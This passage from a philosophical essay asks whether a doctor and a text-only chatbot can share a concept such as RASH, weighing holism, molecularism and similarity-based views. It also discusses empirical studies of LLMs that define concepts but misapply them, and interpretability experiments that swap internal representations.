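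0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

or about 1 in 23,000. Such a pair would on average disagree about only ten inferences in a thousand, and most people would say that they obviously had the same concept. On a strict holism they almost certainly do not.

Inferences aren't really independent, because they come in clusters. A doctor who learns that a drug can cause a dangerous rash will change a dozen inferences at once, and two doctors who trained at the same hospital will share whole blocks of them. If the 1,000 dispositions fell into 100 blocks of ten, and the thinkers always agreed or disagreed about a whole block, the probability of complete agreement would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the figure of 1 in 23,000 is only an illustration. But clustering doesn't save strict holism, because 1,000 dispositions is surely far too few. With 10,000 in blocks of ten, the probability is 1 in 23,000 again.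 The two thinkers would also have to agree about SKIN, DRUG and everything connected with them, since RASH depends on those too.

Suppose next that the chatbot agrees with the doctor on each inference with a probability of only 0.9. It would differ from her on about a hundred inferences in a thousand, and if these were independent, the probability of complete agreement would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. They would not really be independent, because the chatbot would mostly agree with her about what doctors have written down and differ on inferences that involve looking and touching. Under strict holism, however, a single difference of any kind is enough to make the concepts different, so ten differences have the same effect as a hundred. By this standard, neither the chatbot nor any other doctor shares a concept with her. Anyone who says that the chatbot lacks the doctor's concept *because* it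 makes different inferences has to say the same about her colleagues, or else explain why some differences count and others do not.

Perhaps two thinkers can share part of a concept's content. Eric Lormand proposed that every concept has many meanings, each a rough test for applying it. In his example, Larry thinks of birds as feathered flying animals, as things that resemble certain birds he has met, and as things that mommy calls "a bird". His brother Moe, who may be blind, has only the last of these, but the brothers can still agree and disagree about birds because they share that meaning. Much like Moe, the chatbot may be able to think of rashes only as the things people call "rashes".

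Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, reply that a consistent holist can't keep even one meaning fixed. If Larry learns something new about feathers, his FEATHER changes, and so does his BIRD. Because he believes that birds are animals, ANIMAL changes too, then HUMAN, then MOMMY. So "thing mommy calls a bird" no longer has the content it had for Moe. The same would happen to "what people call a rash" whenever the doctor learned something about people.

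### What instability would rule out

Under holism, real disagreement, which Fodor took as evidence of shared concepts, would be impossible. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, gives the example of two people who seem to disagree about whether rattling snakes are dangerous but must mean different things by the words. Agreement is hardly any easier to explain, since two people who both think rattling snakes are dangerous are sure to differ over something else about snakes, so they too would mean different things.

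Holism makes changing one's mind just as puzzling. Suppose a historian believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and then finds evidence that he did not. When she gives up the belief, she also gives up some inferences about Bernini, which changes what she means by his name. So there is no single claim that she once accepted and now rejects.

Holism also implies that people could not tell each other anything new, because a listener could fully understand a speaker only if he already believed everything she did. If a doctor tells a colleague that a new drug causes rashes, this is news only if he did not already believe it. But in that case his concept of a rash differs from hers, and he does not fully understand what she said.

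Finally, as with Fodor's thirsty people, holism would rule out psychological laws about particular beliefs, such as the law that believing oneself to be in immediate danger releases adrenalin. Holists have a fairly good answer to this. Block suggests that real laws generalise over contents without mentioning any in particular. For example, anyone who wants a goal and believes that an action is required for it will try to perform that action. This could be true even if no two people ever had the same goal. Block compares the statement about adrenalin to "large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which is true but not a law of physics. A general law could also cover both the doctor and the chatbot without their sharing a single concept. Block's suggestion therefore weakens Fodor's claim that psychology requires shared concepts, but it doesn't help holists explain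 disagreement or communication.

Some holists accept these consequences and say that similar content is good enough, or that a community's inferences, rather than an individual's, fix meaning. There are also three ways to keep identical content.

### Two factors

One is to divide meaning in two, as Block and Hartry Field do. *Narrow content* is the concept's role inside the thinker, from what reaches the senses to how the body moves. *Wide content* is what the concept refers to, or what makes thoughts containing it true. Block illustrates the division with Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. If Block's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, he will think that water puts out fires and jump in. His twin on Twin Earth, who is exactly like him inside, will do the same. Their shared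 narrow content explains why both jump, although one is thinking about water and the other about XYZ.

Field gave the more exact version. Let *P*(*A* | *C*) be how confident a thinker would be in sentence *A*, given sentence *C*. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same role for her if

*P*(*A* | *C*) = *P*(*B* | *C*) for every sentence *C*.

Field's test is holistic because *C* can be any sentence. It can be used to check whether "shingles" and "herpes zoster" play the same role for one doctor, but not whether the doctor and the chatbot use "shingles" in the same way, because the probabilities measure one person's confidence. Block also reports Gilbert Harman's calculation that a thinker with only thirty pieces of possible evidence would have to keep track of about a billion conditional probabilities.

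The two-factor theory gives a sensible account of the doctor and the chatbot. As long as both concepts refer to rashes, they share wide content, so if the chatbot tells a user that she has a rash and the doctor denies it, one of them is wrong. The concepts differ in narrow content, which helps explain why the doctor looks at the arm and the chatbot asks another question. Two doctors' concepts also differ in narrow content, though probably by less.

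Block applies the theory to a similar case. Fodor had objected that a sighted person and a blind person can share the concept WATER even though they recognise water differently. Block answers that their concepts might still have the same role if we describe it abstractly enough, but he concedes that the main thing they share is probably reference. Reference is the part of the theory that is not holistic, and Margolis and Laurence say that a theory of this kind makes content stable only to the extent that the theory is not holistic. So someone who accepts it can say that the doctor and the chatbot share content, but cannot credit their inferences for this.

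Block uses another pair of twins to argue that narrow content is still unstable. One grows up where "grug" means beer, the other where it means whiskey. At ten, they know nothing that distinguishes the two drinks, so their GRUG concepts have the same narrow content. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whiskey, and their narrow contents now seem to differ. At least one of those contents must therefore have changed, even though the children only learned an ordinary fact. If the argument works, the doctor's narrow contents change whenever she reads a journal, and the chatbot's change whenever its developers retrain it. Devitt disputes the argument.

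Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what links the two factors. If role and reference are independent, something could have the same narrow content as "water" but refer to the number four. Likewise, a chatbot's concept could play exactly the same role as the doctor's RASH but refer to nothing, or to a prime number.

Block replies that a concept's role determines *how* it gets its reference but not *what* the reference is. If we discovered that Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself and did none of the things the Bible describes, we would say that Moses existed but had not done those things. This shows that we use the name for whoever stands at the start of the right causal chain, whatever he did. Similarly, the role of WATER presumably makes it refer to some stuff that people encounter, which would rule out the number four.

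We could test the chatbot in the same way by asking what it would say if most of the medical literature on shingles turned out to be false. If it answered that doctors had been wrong about shingles, rather than that shingles didn't exist, that would suggest its concept works like ours. But Block warns that even people's intuitions about such cases are not a simple guide to how their terms function. A chatbot's answers are harder to interpret because it may have read thousands of pages about Moses and the fig merchant.

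### Contents for a particular occasion

Bilgrami rejects the division between wide and narrow content and keeps a single kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a concept's *aggregate content*, which depends on everything the thinker believes, from its *local content*, which depends only on the beliefs that matter on a particular occasion. For example, one person may know sugar's chemical formula and another its part in the slave trade. But when one offers the other sugar in her coffee, all that matters is that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. They both believe this, so on this occasion they mean the same thing by "sugar". Molecularists also tie content to a small set of beliefs, but they hold that the set is the same on every occasion.

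On this view, the doctor and the chatbot share RASH in some conversations but not others. When a parent asks about spots that do not fade under a glass, both use the belief that such spots can be a sign of a dangerous infection. The doctor's memories of itching and the chatbot's statistics about drugs don't matter here. But if a medical student asks how to tell two rashes apart by touch, the doctor draws on beliefs she formed by touching rashes, while the chatbot has only descriptions. This seems close to how people judge such cases, since they trust a colleague from another specialty on some questions but not others.

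Bilgrami's account runs into trouble when the parties disagree. Suppose the doctor thinks an antibiotic caused a patient's rash and the chatbot thinks a virus did. Their beliefs about antibiotics and rashes are relevant and differ, so they seem to mean different things. Bilgrami can avoid this by stipulating that the local content includes only what both parties accept, but then the local content no longer explains what they do. The doctor stops the antibiotic because of the belief that it caused the rash, and the stipulation leaves that belief out.

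Shared mistakes cause another problem for Bilgrami's view. The Encyclopedia describes two people who both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane. If someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant, this shared belief is relevant, so "sugar" would have to be a correct answer. But it isn't, because sugar also comes from beet. The same problem arises when the view is applied to chatbots. A chatbot and a doctor have often learned from the same textbooks, so they will make some of the same mistakes, and local content would make those mistaken beliefs true.

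Sharing even one relevant belief also requires shared concepts. The doctor and the chatbot can both believe that spots that do not fade are dangerous only if they share SPOT, FADE and DANGEROUS. Margolis and Laurence raised the same difficulty for Larry and Moe. Bilgrami could restrict those concepts to the occasion too, but then the doctor and the chatbot would have to share some beliefs from the start.

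### Different inferences, the same content

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that even if all of a thinker's inferences fix a content, the content can stay the same when some of the inferences change. The two-factor theory and Bilgrami's view both accept that any change in the inferences would then change the content. A student's final grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but two students can get the same grade with different marks, so the function from marks to grades is *many-to-one*. Contents would be unstable only if the function from inferences to contents were *one-to-one*, with different inferences always giving different contents.

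Suppose an exam counts for 60 per cent of the final mark, quizzes for 20 and homework for 20, and an A requires 90. A student with 95 on the exam, 85 on the quizzes and 85 on the homework has a final mark of 91, as does a student with 90, 95 and 90. If the first student's quiz mark falls to 80, her final mark is 90 and she still gets an A. If it falls to 75, her final mark is 89 and she doesn't. The quizzes count towards her grade even though the first drop didn't change it. Jackman argues that a belief can likewise help determine a content even if some changes to the belief leave the content the same.

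He also describes a function from beliefs to contents that would work in this way. It uses a *principle of charity*, which N. L. Wilson proposed and Donald Davidson developed. On this principle, a speaker's words refer to whatever makes the most of her beliefs true, with more weight for beliefs central to her thinking. Suppose Peter thinks elephants are afraid of mice and Mary does not. Elephants are the animals that make most of Peter's "elephant" beliefs true, and most of Mary's too. So they mean the same thing by "elephant" and really do disagree about whether elephants fear mice. If Peter later adopts Mary's view, he has changed his mind about the same animals.

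One objection is that charity would make people's mistakes true. If someone regularly calls salamanders "lizards", perhaps his word refers to both lizards and salamanders. Jackman replies that the speaker also believes that all lizards are reptiles and that he uses "lizard" to mean what zoologists mean. These beliefs matter more to him than his opinion of any one salamander, and both would be false if "lizard" covered salamanders. So his word refers only to lizards, and he is wrong about the salamander.

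If we grant that the chatbot has beliefs, the principle clearly implies that its concept is about rashes. The chatbot believes that rashes appear on the skin, that they can itch and blister, and that measles causes them. Bruises appear on the skin, but measles does not cause them. The written reports of rashes that the chatbot actually receives would make hardly any of its beliefs true, since reports don't itch or blister. Rashes fit far better than either. The doctor has many beliefs that the chatbot lacks, about how particular rashes look and feel, and rashes make those true as well. So two very different sets of beliefs lead to the same content. Jackman says explicitly that people's conceptions can be radically different and still fit the same objects.

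This answers step 2 of Fodor's argument, on which a shared concept requires a shared role. A many-to-one holist can agree that all of a concept's inferences help to *determine* its content, while denying that they *individuate* it. Two thinkers can then share a concept without agreeing on all 1,000 inferences, so the probability that they would agree no longer matters. Pagin (1997), in *Is Compositionality Compatible with Holism*, likewise concludes that holists can give an acceptable account of how to individuate meanings, and therefore of communication. Jackman's view also answers Fodor and Lepore's question about the number four, because the beliefs that make up a thinker's conception also determine what she refers to, so nothing else has to link her conception to its referent.

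Jackman's *Notes to Meaning Holism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call this "metasemantic" holism, a view about what determines meanings and not about the meanings themselves. It may no longer seem like holism, but the three-step argument doesn't support anything stronger unless holists add that the function is one-to-one, which they would need a theory of meaning to show. Some holists have such a theory, including the many functionalists who believe that a concept's content simply *is* its inferential role. For them, different roles must be different contents, so the many-to-one reply is not available.

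Jackman's version also has a drawback. It makes only referential content stable, so "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same Roman, have the same content, as do "London" and "Londres". To explain Pierre's behaviour, a holist must also appeal to his conceptions, which do change with every belief. The reply therefore explains how the doctor and the chatbot could share referential content, but not how they could share a mode of presentation. It also requires that there be facts about what the chatbot believes. A charitable interpreter needs to know what those beliefs are, but when GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it, it was unclear whether to count the explanation or the violation as its view of the scheme.

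The principle gives some beliefs more weight than others, but Jackman argues that even beliefs with little weight can change a concept's content if enough of them change, just as a run of bad quizzes can lower a student's grade from an A. Losing one textbook fact about rashes would make no difference to what the chatbot's RASH refers to, but if the chatbot lost most of those facts, its remaining beliefs might fit bruises just as well. Jackman therefore rejects the objection, which a molecularist might raise, that the heavily weighted beliefs are the privileged set under another name.

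## Molecularism: content fixed by a few core inferences

Molecularists hold that a privileged set of inferences, the concept's *core*, fixes its content. On this view, the doctor and the chatbot could share RASH if they agreed on its core, even if they differed about almost everything else to do with rashes. This makes sharing a concept far easier than it is under strict holism. Suppose a core contains three independent inferences, and the chatbot agrees with the doctor on each with a probability of 0.9. The chance that they agree on all three is then 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. For two doctors who agree on each with a probability of 0.99, it is about 97 per cent. But molecularists have to say which inferences are in the core. This is easy for AND and harder for CHASE, and there is no agreed answer for RASH.

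### AND

A thinker who has AND makes three kinds of inference:

- from *p* and *q*, to *p* AND *q*
- from *p* AND *q*, to *p*
- from *p* AND *q*, to *q*

Logicians call the first an introduction rule and the other two elimination rules. The doctor follows the introduction rule when she finds a rash, then a fever, and notes "rash and fever". The chatbot follows an elimination rule when it reads "I have a rash and a fever" and records a rash.

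If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, they completely fix when *p* AND *q* is true. When *p* and *q* are both true, the introduction rule makes *p* AND *q* true. When either is false, *p* AND *q* must be false, because otherwise one of the elimination rules would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Without the step to *q*, the rules would not determine whether *p* AND *q* is true when *p* is true and *q* is false, and "*p* AND *q*" could mean the same as *p*.

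In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke built a general theory on cases like this. He individuates a concept by its *possession condition*, which is what a thinker must do to have it. To have AND, she must find the three inferences primitively compelling, and must do so because of their form. "Primitively" means that they strike her as right without being derived from anything else. The content of AND is then whatever makes the inferences preserve truth. This condition doesn't involve rashes or fevers, so the doctor and the chatbot can share AND whatever else they disagree about.

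Not every set of rules produces a content, however. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let people infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and then *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". People could therefore use it to infer any claim from any other. When *p* is true and *q* is false, the first step requires "*p* tonk *q*" to be true and the second requires it to be false. So the rules for AND fix a content only because some assignment of truth and falsity fits them.

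### From CHASE to RASH

The usual suggestion for CHASE is *try to catch*. Anyone who believes that a dog is chasing a cat should infer that the dog is trying to catch it. The reverse inference is less safe, since a spider in its web tries to catch flies without chasing them. The core presumably also includes something about following. But a gardener who chases a cat off her flower beds follows it without trying to catch it. A molecularist can reply that "chase" has two senses. That may be true, but if molecularists can add a sense whenever someone finds a counterexample, no counterexample could show that they have the wrong core.

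CHASE also differs from AND because its core contains other concepts. Two people share it only if they share TRY and CATCH, which must have cores of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which the meaning of "kill" depends on those of "cause" and "die". Unless these chains of dependence end in concepts that get their content in some other way, molecularism moves closer to holism.

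RASH is even harder to define. Defining it as a change in the colour or texture of the skin would include scars. Many rashes itch, but many others don't. Most clear up, but eczema can last for years. Bruises and spots that don't fade when a glass is pressed against them are both caused by bleeding under the skin, but doctors call only the spots a rash. Two doctors who gave different definitions would probably blame the definitions, and neither would conclude that the other lacked the concept.

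Peacocke's theory also allows possession conditions that involve perception. To have RED, for example, a thinker must be willing to judge that something is red when it looks red to her in normal conditions. If RASH had a condition like this, a chatbot that only receives text could not fully possess it, however good its inferences were. But a doctor blind from birth could not either, at least for rashes too flat to feel, so the condition seems too strict. Peacocke does allow us to credit people with concepts they only partly grasp, based partly on the language they share with others.

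Even an agreed core might not be enough to fix content. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, David Chalmers points out that it is easy to permute the contents of many representations without changing any of their inferential roles. We could reinterpret the chatbot's RASH as being about bruises, and carefully reinterpret ITCHY, MEASLES and its other concepts to match, so that every inference that preserved truth before still does. We therefore cannot determine from the inferences which interpretation is correct. A molecularist about RASH seems to need some link between the core and actual rashes.

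### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

If the core of BACHELOR includes the inference to UNMARRIED, then "all bachelors are unmarried" seems true because of what it means. We would need evidence about bachelors to establish that "all bachelors are untidy" is true. Philosophers call truths of meaning *analytic* and truths of fact *synthetic*. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that nobody had explained the difference.

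One of Quine's arguments is that explanations of "analytic" are circular. We might call a sentence analytic if replacing words with their synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as "all bachelors are unmarried" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried". We then need to explain what synonyms are, perhaps as words we can swap without making a true sentence false. In most sentences, though, we can also swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. The swap does fail in "necessarily, all creatures with hearts have hearts", since an animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible. But Quine thought that we understand "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic".

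He also argued that people could give up any sentence if the evidence became strange enough. "Atoms cannot be split" once looked like part of what "atom" meant, and the word comes from the Greek for "indivisible". Physicists gave up the sentence but kept talking about atoms. If the inference from ATOM to INDIVISIBLE was in the core, they lost the concept without noticing. If it wasn't, it's hard to see what distinguished it from the core inferences.

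Timothy Williamson raises a different problem in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) by describing competent speakers who reject inferences that seem as safe as any. One of them, Peter, thinks "every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs. A conspiracy theory has also convinced him that there are no foxes, so he rejects "every vixen is a vixen". Peter is badly wrong about foxes and perhaps about logic, but he speaks English as well as his neighbours do, and they can argue with him about whether every vixen is a vixen.

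Williamson also uses a real expert, the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published a counterexample to the rule that from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p* we may infer *q*. Most people would put this rule in the core of IF. Before the American election of 1980, polls had the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. It was also reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee clearly knew what "if" meant, whether or not he was right about the rule.

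We can construct such a case even for AND. A logician might think that vague sentences are neither true nor false, that any conjunction with a vague part is also neither true nor false, and that we may accept any sentence that isn't false. If *p* is vague and *q* is false, she would accept "*p* and *q*" but reject *q*.

### Replies to Quine and Williamson

Paul Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is true purely because of its meaning, since "all bachelors are unmarried" is also about bachelors. But he thinks that understanding some sentences and inferences can be enough to justify accepting them, and that this is all we need, at least for logic. He asks what could fix the meaning of "and" if our inferences with it don't.

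Williamson's experts directly challenge this view because they understand the inferences and reject them. One reply is that they still find the inferences compelling, just as two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Peacocke's condition for AND requires only that the inferences be compelling. Williamson answers that someone could stop finding them compelling after years of following a theory and still understand the word. Another reply is to limit the core to simple cases. McGee did not dispute the rule in such cases, for example when someone infers that the match is off because it is raining. But this only postpones the problem, since another expert may have a theory that rejects the simple cases too.

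Michael Devitt defends molecularism by separating it from any claim about what people know. In his view, we attribute meanings to explain behaviour and to learn about the world from what others say, and the inferences that matter for these purposes are those that determine what a word refers to. Which inferences do this is an empirical question, so people can be wrong about their own cores. Quine's attack therefore mostly doesn't apply to Devitt's view, since Devitt agrees that no knowledge is immune to experience. The view also explains how Peter could reject a sentence that expresses part of his own core. But it implies that neither the doctor nor anyone else can find the core of RASH by thinking about it. If some direct link to rashes fixes what RASH refers to, its core may contain no inferences at all.

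Chalmers answers Quine's point about revision with a test based on probability. Let *S* be "atoms cannot be split" and *E* the experimental evidence that led physicists to reject it. A thinker who updates in the standard way and then learns *E*, and nothing else relevant, should have

*P*new(*S*) = *P*old(*S* | *E*)

Suppose a chemist in 1890 would have put *P*(*S* | *E*) at 0.05. If she later saw the evidence and rejected *S*, she simply learned something. But if she would have put it at 0.95, because she would have said that anything that split was not an atom, and she still rejected *S* after seeing the evidence, then either she reasoned badly or "atom" had changed its meaning for her. So even if people can give up any sentence, there may still be a difference between changing one's mind and changing one's concepts. The test relies on an independent standard of good reasoning, which a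 follower of Quine may not accept. It also compares a thinker with her earlier self, so it doesn't directly show whether the chatbot and the doctor share a concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers have become more optimistic about the analytic/synthetic distinction in recent decades, though it remains controversial. Molecularists should concede that a person can have a concept without accepting any particular sentence, and that they have no list of core inferences for most ordinary concepts. Williamson has to explain why someone who never made *any* of the usual inferences with "and" would not understand it. He can say that understanding requires making enough of them but no particular one. This fits his experts well, but it replaces the core with a large, vague collection of inferences.

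### What making an inference requires of a machine

Suppose a chatbot almost always goes from "*p* and *q*" to *p*. It might do this because it has the concept AND, or because it tends to repeat part of its input. If it is only repeating, it would also go from "*p* or *q*" to *p*, so a test that included both would reveal the problem. Peacocke requires that a thinker make the inference *because of its form*, which rules out such shortcuts. A high success rate on familiar sentences is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot has AND. Made-up words would be a better test, since a system that follows the form can infer that the wug is red from "the wug is red and the dax is green".

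But we can't require perfect reliability, because people don't have it. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been politically active as a student. About 85 per cent of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Few would conclude that these people lacked the concept AND. They would readily infer from "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" that she is a bank teller, and the mistake appears when they judge by how well a description fits her.

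So a machine should make the core inferences reliably in straightforward cases, for reasons related to the concept, and its mistakes should have some other explanation. We can measure how often it is right from its answers, but its reasons are easier to study by examining its internal workings.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined. For the sorting task, they collected 2,030 graded answers about examples such as poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, games devised by economics students, and 40 posts from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They also graded 224 examples that the models produced and 791 answers to editing tasks, such as filling a gap in a haiku. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add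 up to more than the third, but when asked for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that was not between 5 and 9. After defining a concept correctly, Claude 3.5 failed 23 per cent of the production tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62 per cent.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either, since students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the study for having no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. The post also objects that they doubled the error rates so that guessing would score 1. This is a fair warning about the sorting task, where a reported rate of 0.55 means that about 27 per cent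 of the answers were wrong. But the post also halves the rates for production and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so the 40 per cent failure rate on those two tasks stands. The published version of the study gives the overall sorting rate as 0.44, which must be a mistake if it is an average, since it is lower than every model's rate.

They did consider whether one definition is too easy a test. A model that had only defined a concept correctly scored 0.19 on ten further sorting questions, and one that had also sorted four examples correctly scored 0.40. They call this a modest gain, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

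A test of whether the models were at least consistent is more useful for molecularism. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own answer in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. If a model has a different but stable concept, its two answers should agree. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in only one or two per cent. The average across nine models was 11 per cent. (These figures are half the published ones because the researchers doubled the rates.) Claude 3.5 was among the best at producing examples, yet it contradicted itself about 30 per cent of the time, which suggests that its trouble was often in judging examples.

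In another test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. Even o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. The researchers treat every such error as a misunderstanding of the concept, but some could be slips. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. It may have had a poor grasp of cousins or miscounted the generations.

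*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion. The six models in the study sometimes invented requirements and claimed that a correct definition failed to meet them. At other times, they didn't notice that something essential was missing. The paper attributes these errors to a superficial grasp of how the terms are related. A general tendency to say no would explain the invented requirements equally well, but not the missed omissions.

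### Changing a representation to see what follows

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on an inference from a representation by replacing the representation and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the likely steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of Austin in a simplified copy of the model with 30 million features, then tested each step in the original. Replacing Texas with California made the model name Sacramento instead. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on those that prepared the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on those for Texas. The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut that led to Austin without going through Texas. The model apparently had two reasons for the same correct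 answer, and only one was an inference about states and their capitals.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* carried out such swaps on a larger scale. For each word, its method finds a direction in the model's internal space that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6, although the question named neither animal. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility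 that the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

A single swap can also change several inferences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In a wider test of sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the method does not capture how the model represents numbers.

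These experiments reveal part of a representation's inferential role, but they can't show which part is the core. The steps from FRANCE to Paris and to the euro depend on the same state, and no molecularist would put either step in the core, since France could move its capital or change its currency. But such an experiment could count against a proposed core. Suppose researchers replaced a chatbot's RASH with BURN, and it suspected different causes but still asked whether the patient had a fever. The question about fever would not depend on RASH, and a molecularist who had put that question in the core of RASH would have to explain why.

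Another of the 2026 experiments may help explain why models can define a concept and then misapply it. The researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of Spanish with its representation of French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an outside commentary, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one. If models define haiku by one route and write them by another, they could do the first well and the second badly without having two concepts of a haiku. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment was about languages and used newer models than the ones that failed at haiku.

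### A different concept, a partial grasp or a slip

When a model misapplies a concept, it may have a different concept, understand ours only partly, or understand ours well but fail to use that understanding. The human cases suggest how to tell these possibilities apart.

| Explanation | Pattern of mistakes | What happens after a correction | Human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different concept | One rival rule predicts the answers | The thinker says that she meant something else | An American who calls crisps "chips" |
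| Incomplete grasp | A consistent mistake, or uncertainty beyond familiar cases | She accepts the correction and applies it to new cases | Someone who thinks haiku have lines of five, eight and five syllables |
| Slip | Mistakes that come and go with the wording or difficulty of the task | She could often have found the mistake by checking | Someone who knows the rule for haiku but miscounts a line |

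Consistent mistakes don't show whether someone has a different concept or an incomplete grasp of the same one, since the person who is wrong about haiku is as consistent as the American. But only the person who is wrong about haiku accepts correction. Chatbots often agree with whoever corrects them, so their agreement would be little evidence that they had accepted a correction unless they also got new cases right.

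The evidence gives little support to the idea that the models have different concepts. GPT-4o contradicted itself too often for any one rival rule to explain its answers. Failures in 40 per cent of tasks are also too common to dismiss as slips without a good explanation of what went wrong, although GPT-4o seemed to slip when it wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then recognised that they didn't. Most of these failures are therefore better described as an incomplete grasp, until someone shows that the models do well when they have time to check their work. The case of o3-mini is less clear, because its consistent judgements of its own examples fit either a good grasp or a stable misunderstanding, and the researchers did not look for a rule behind its mistakes.

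To settle such a case, researchers could check whether a rival rule that fits half of a model's mistakes also predicts the other half. They could also replace the representation the model uses to define the concept and see whether its use of the concept changes too. If a chatbot defined rashes correctly but called every bruise a rash, and both the definition and the mistake depended on the same representation, the mistake would be hard to explain as a slip.

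## Similar content in place of identical content

Many holists accept that no two people have exactly the same concepts, but think this matters little because people's concepts are similar. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block held this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Paul Churchland and Joey Pollock among others who have defended versions of it. On this view, two doctors can agree on a treatment for a rash if their concepts of a rash are similar enough for that purpose.

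Requiring only similar content restores a difference that strict holism had lost. If a colleague disagrees with the doctor about ten inferences in a thousand and a chatbot disagrees with her about a hundred, the colleague's concept is now much closer to hers than the chatbot's is. Whether the chatbot shares RASH becomes a matter of degree, so the holist has to explain how to measure similarity and how much of it is enough.

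Some pairs of people will score low on almost any measure of similarity. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Omaha, where someone who has never been there may share hardly any of a native's beliefs about it, yet both mean the same city. A holist can respond by comparing only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation, as Bilgrami does, but requiring them to be similar instead of identical, as he required.

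### Counting shared beliefs

The natural way to measure similarity is to count. If *A* is the set of the doctor's beliefs about rashes and *B* is her colleague's, we might say that

similarity = (number of beliefs in both *A* and *B*) / (number of beliefs in *A*, *B* or both)

If two doctors each have ten beliefs and share eight of them, they have twelve distinct beliefs between them, and the similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67.

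Fodor objects, in his discussion of George Washington, that counting shared beliefs presupposes identical contents. This objection is most serious for holists. According to strict holism, the two doctors share no beliefs, since every concept in the colleague's belief that rashes can itch differs slightly from the doctor's. Counting shared beliefs therefore gives a similarity of zero, whether we compare the doctor with her colleague or with the chatbot.

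The Encyclopedia suggests that holists who divide meaning into two factors can solve this problem by counting two beliefs as the same if the same facts would make them true. Both doctors have a belief that is true if and only if rashes can itch, so that belief goes into both sets, however differently the doctors think of itching. We could include the chatbot too, provided its concepts refer to rashes and itching. But this solution relies on identical referential content, so similarity supplements identical content rather than replacing it.

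Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, add that similar content couldn't replace identical content even if someone found a way to measure the similarity. For example, being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so if "is dead" stood for a range of properties similar to being dead, "Nixon is dead" might be true of a Nixon who was still in a coma. Dogs are similar to cats, but "dogs are cats" isn't even roughly true, so it doesn't help to say that such sentences are only roughly true when things are roughly as they describe.

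Similarity also gets lost when concepts combine. A word has to contribute its meaning to every sentence it appears in. Identity of meaning is preserved through any number of such steps, but similarity may not be. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because both animals are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions, because both are dangerous. But nothing in "the explosion caused a lot of damage" is similar in meaning to "cat".

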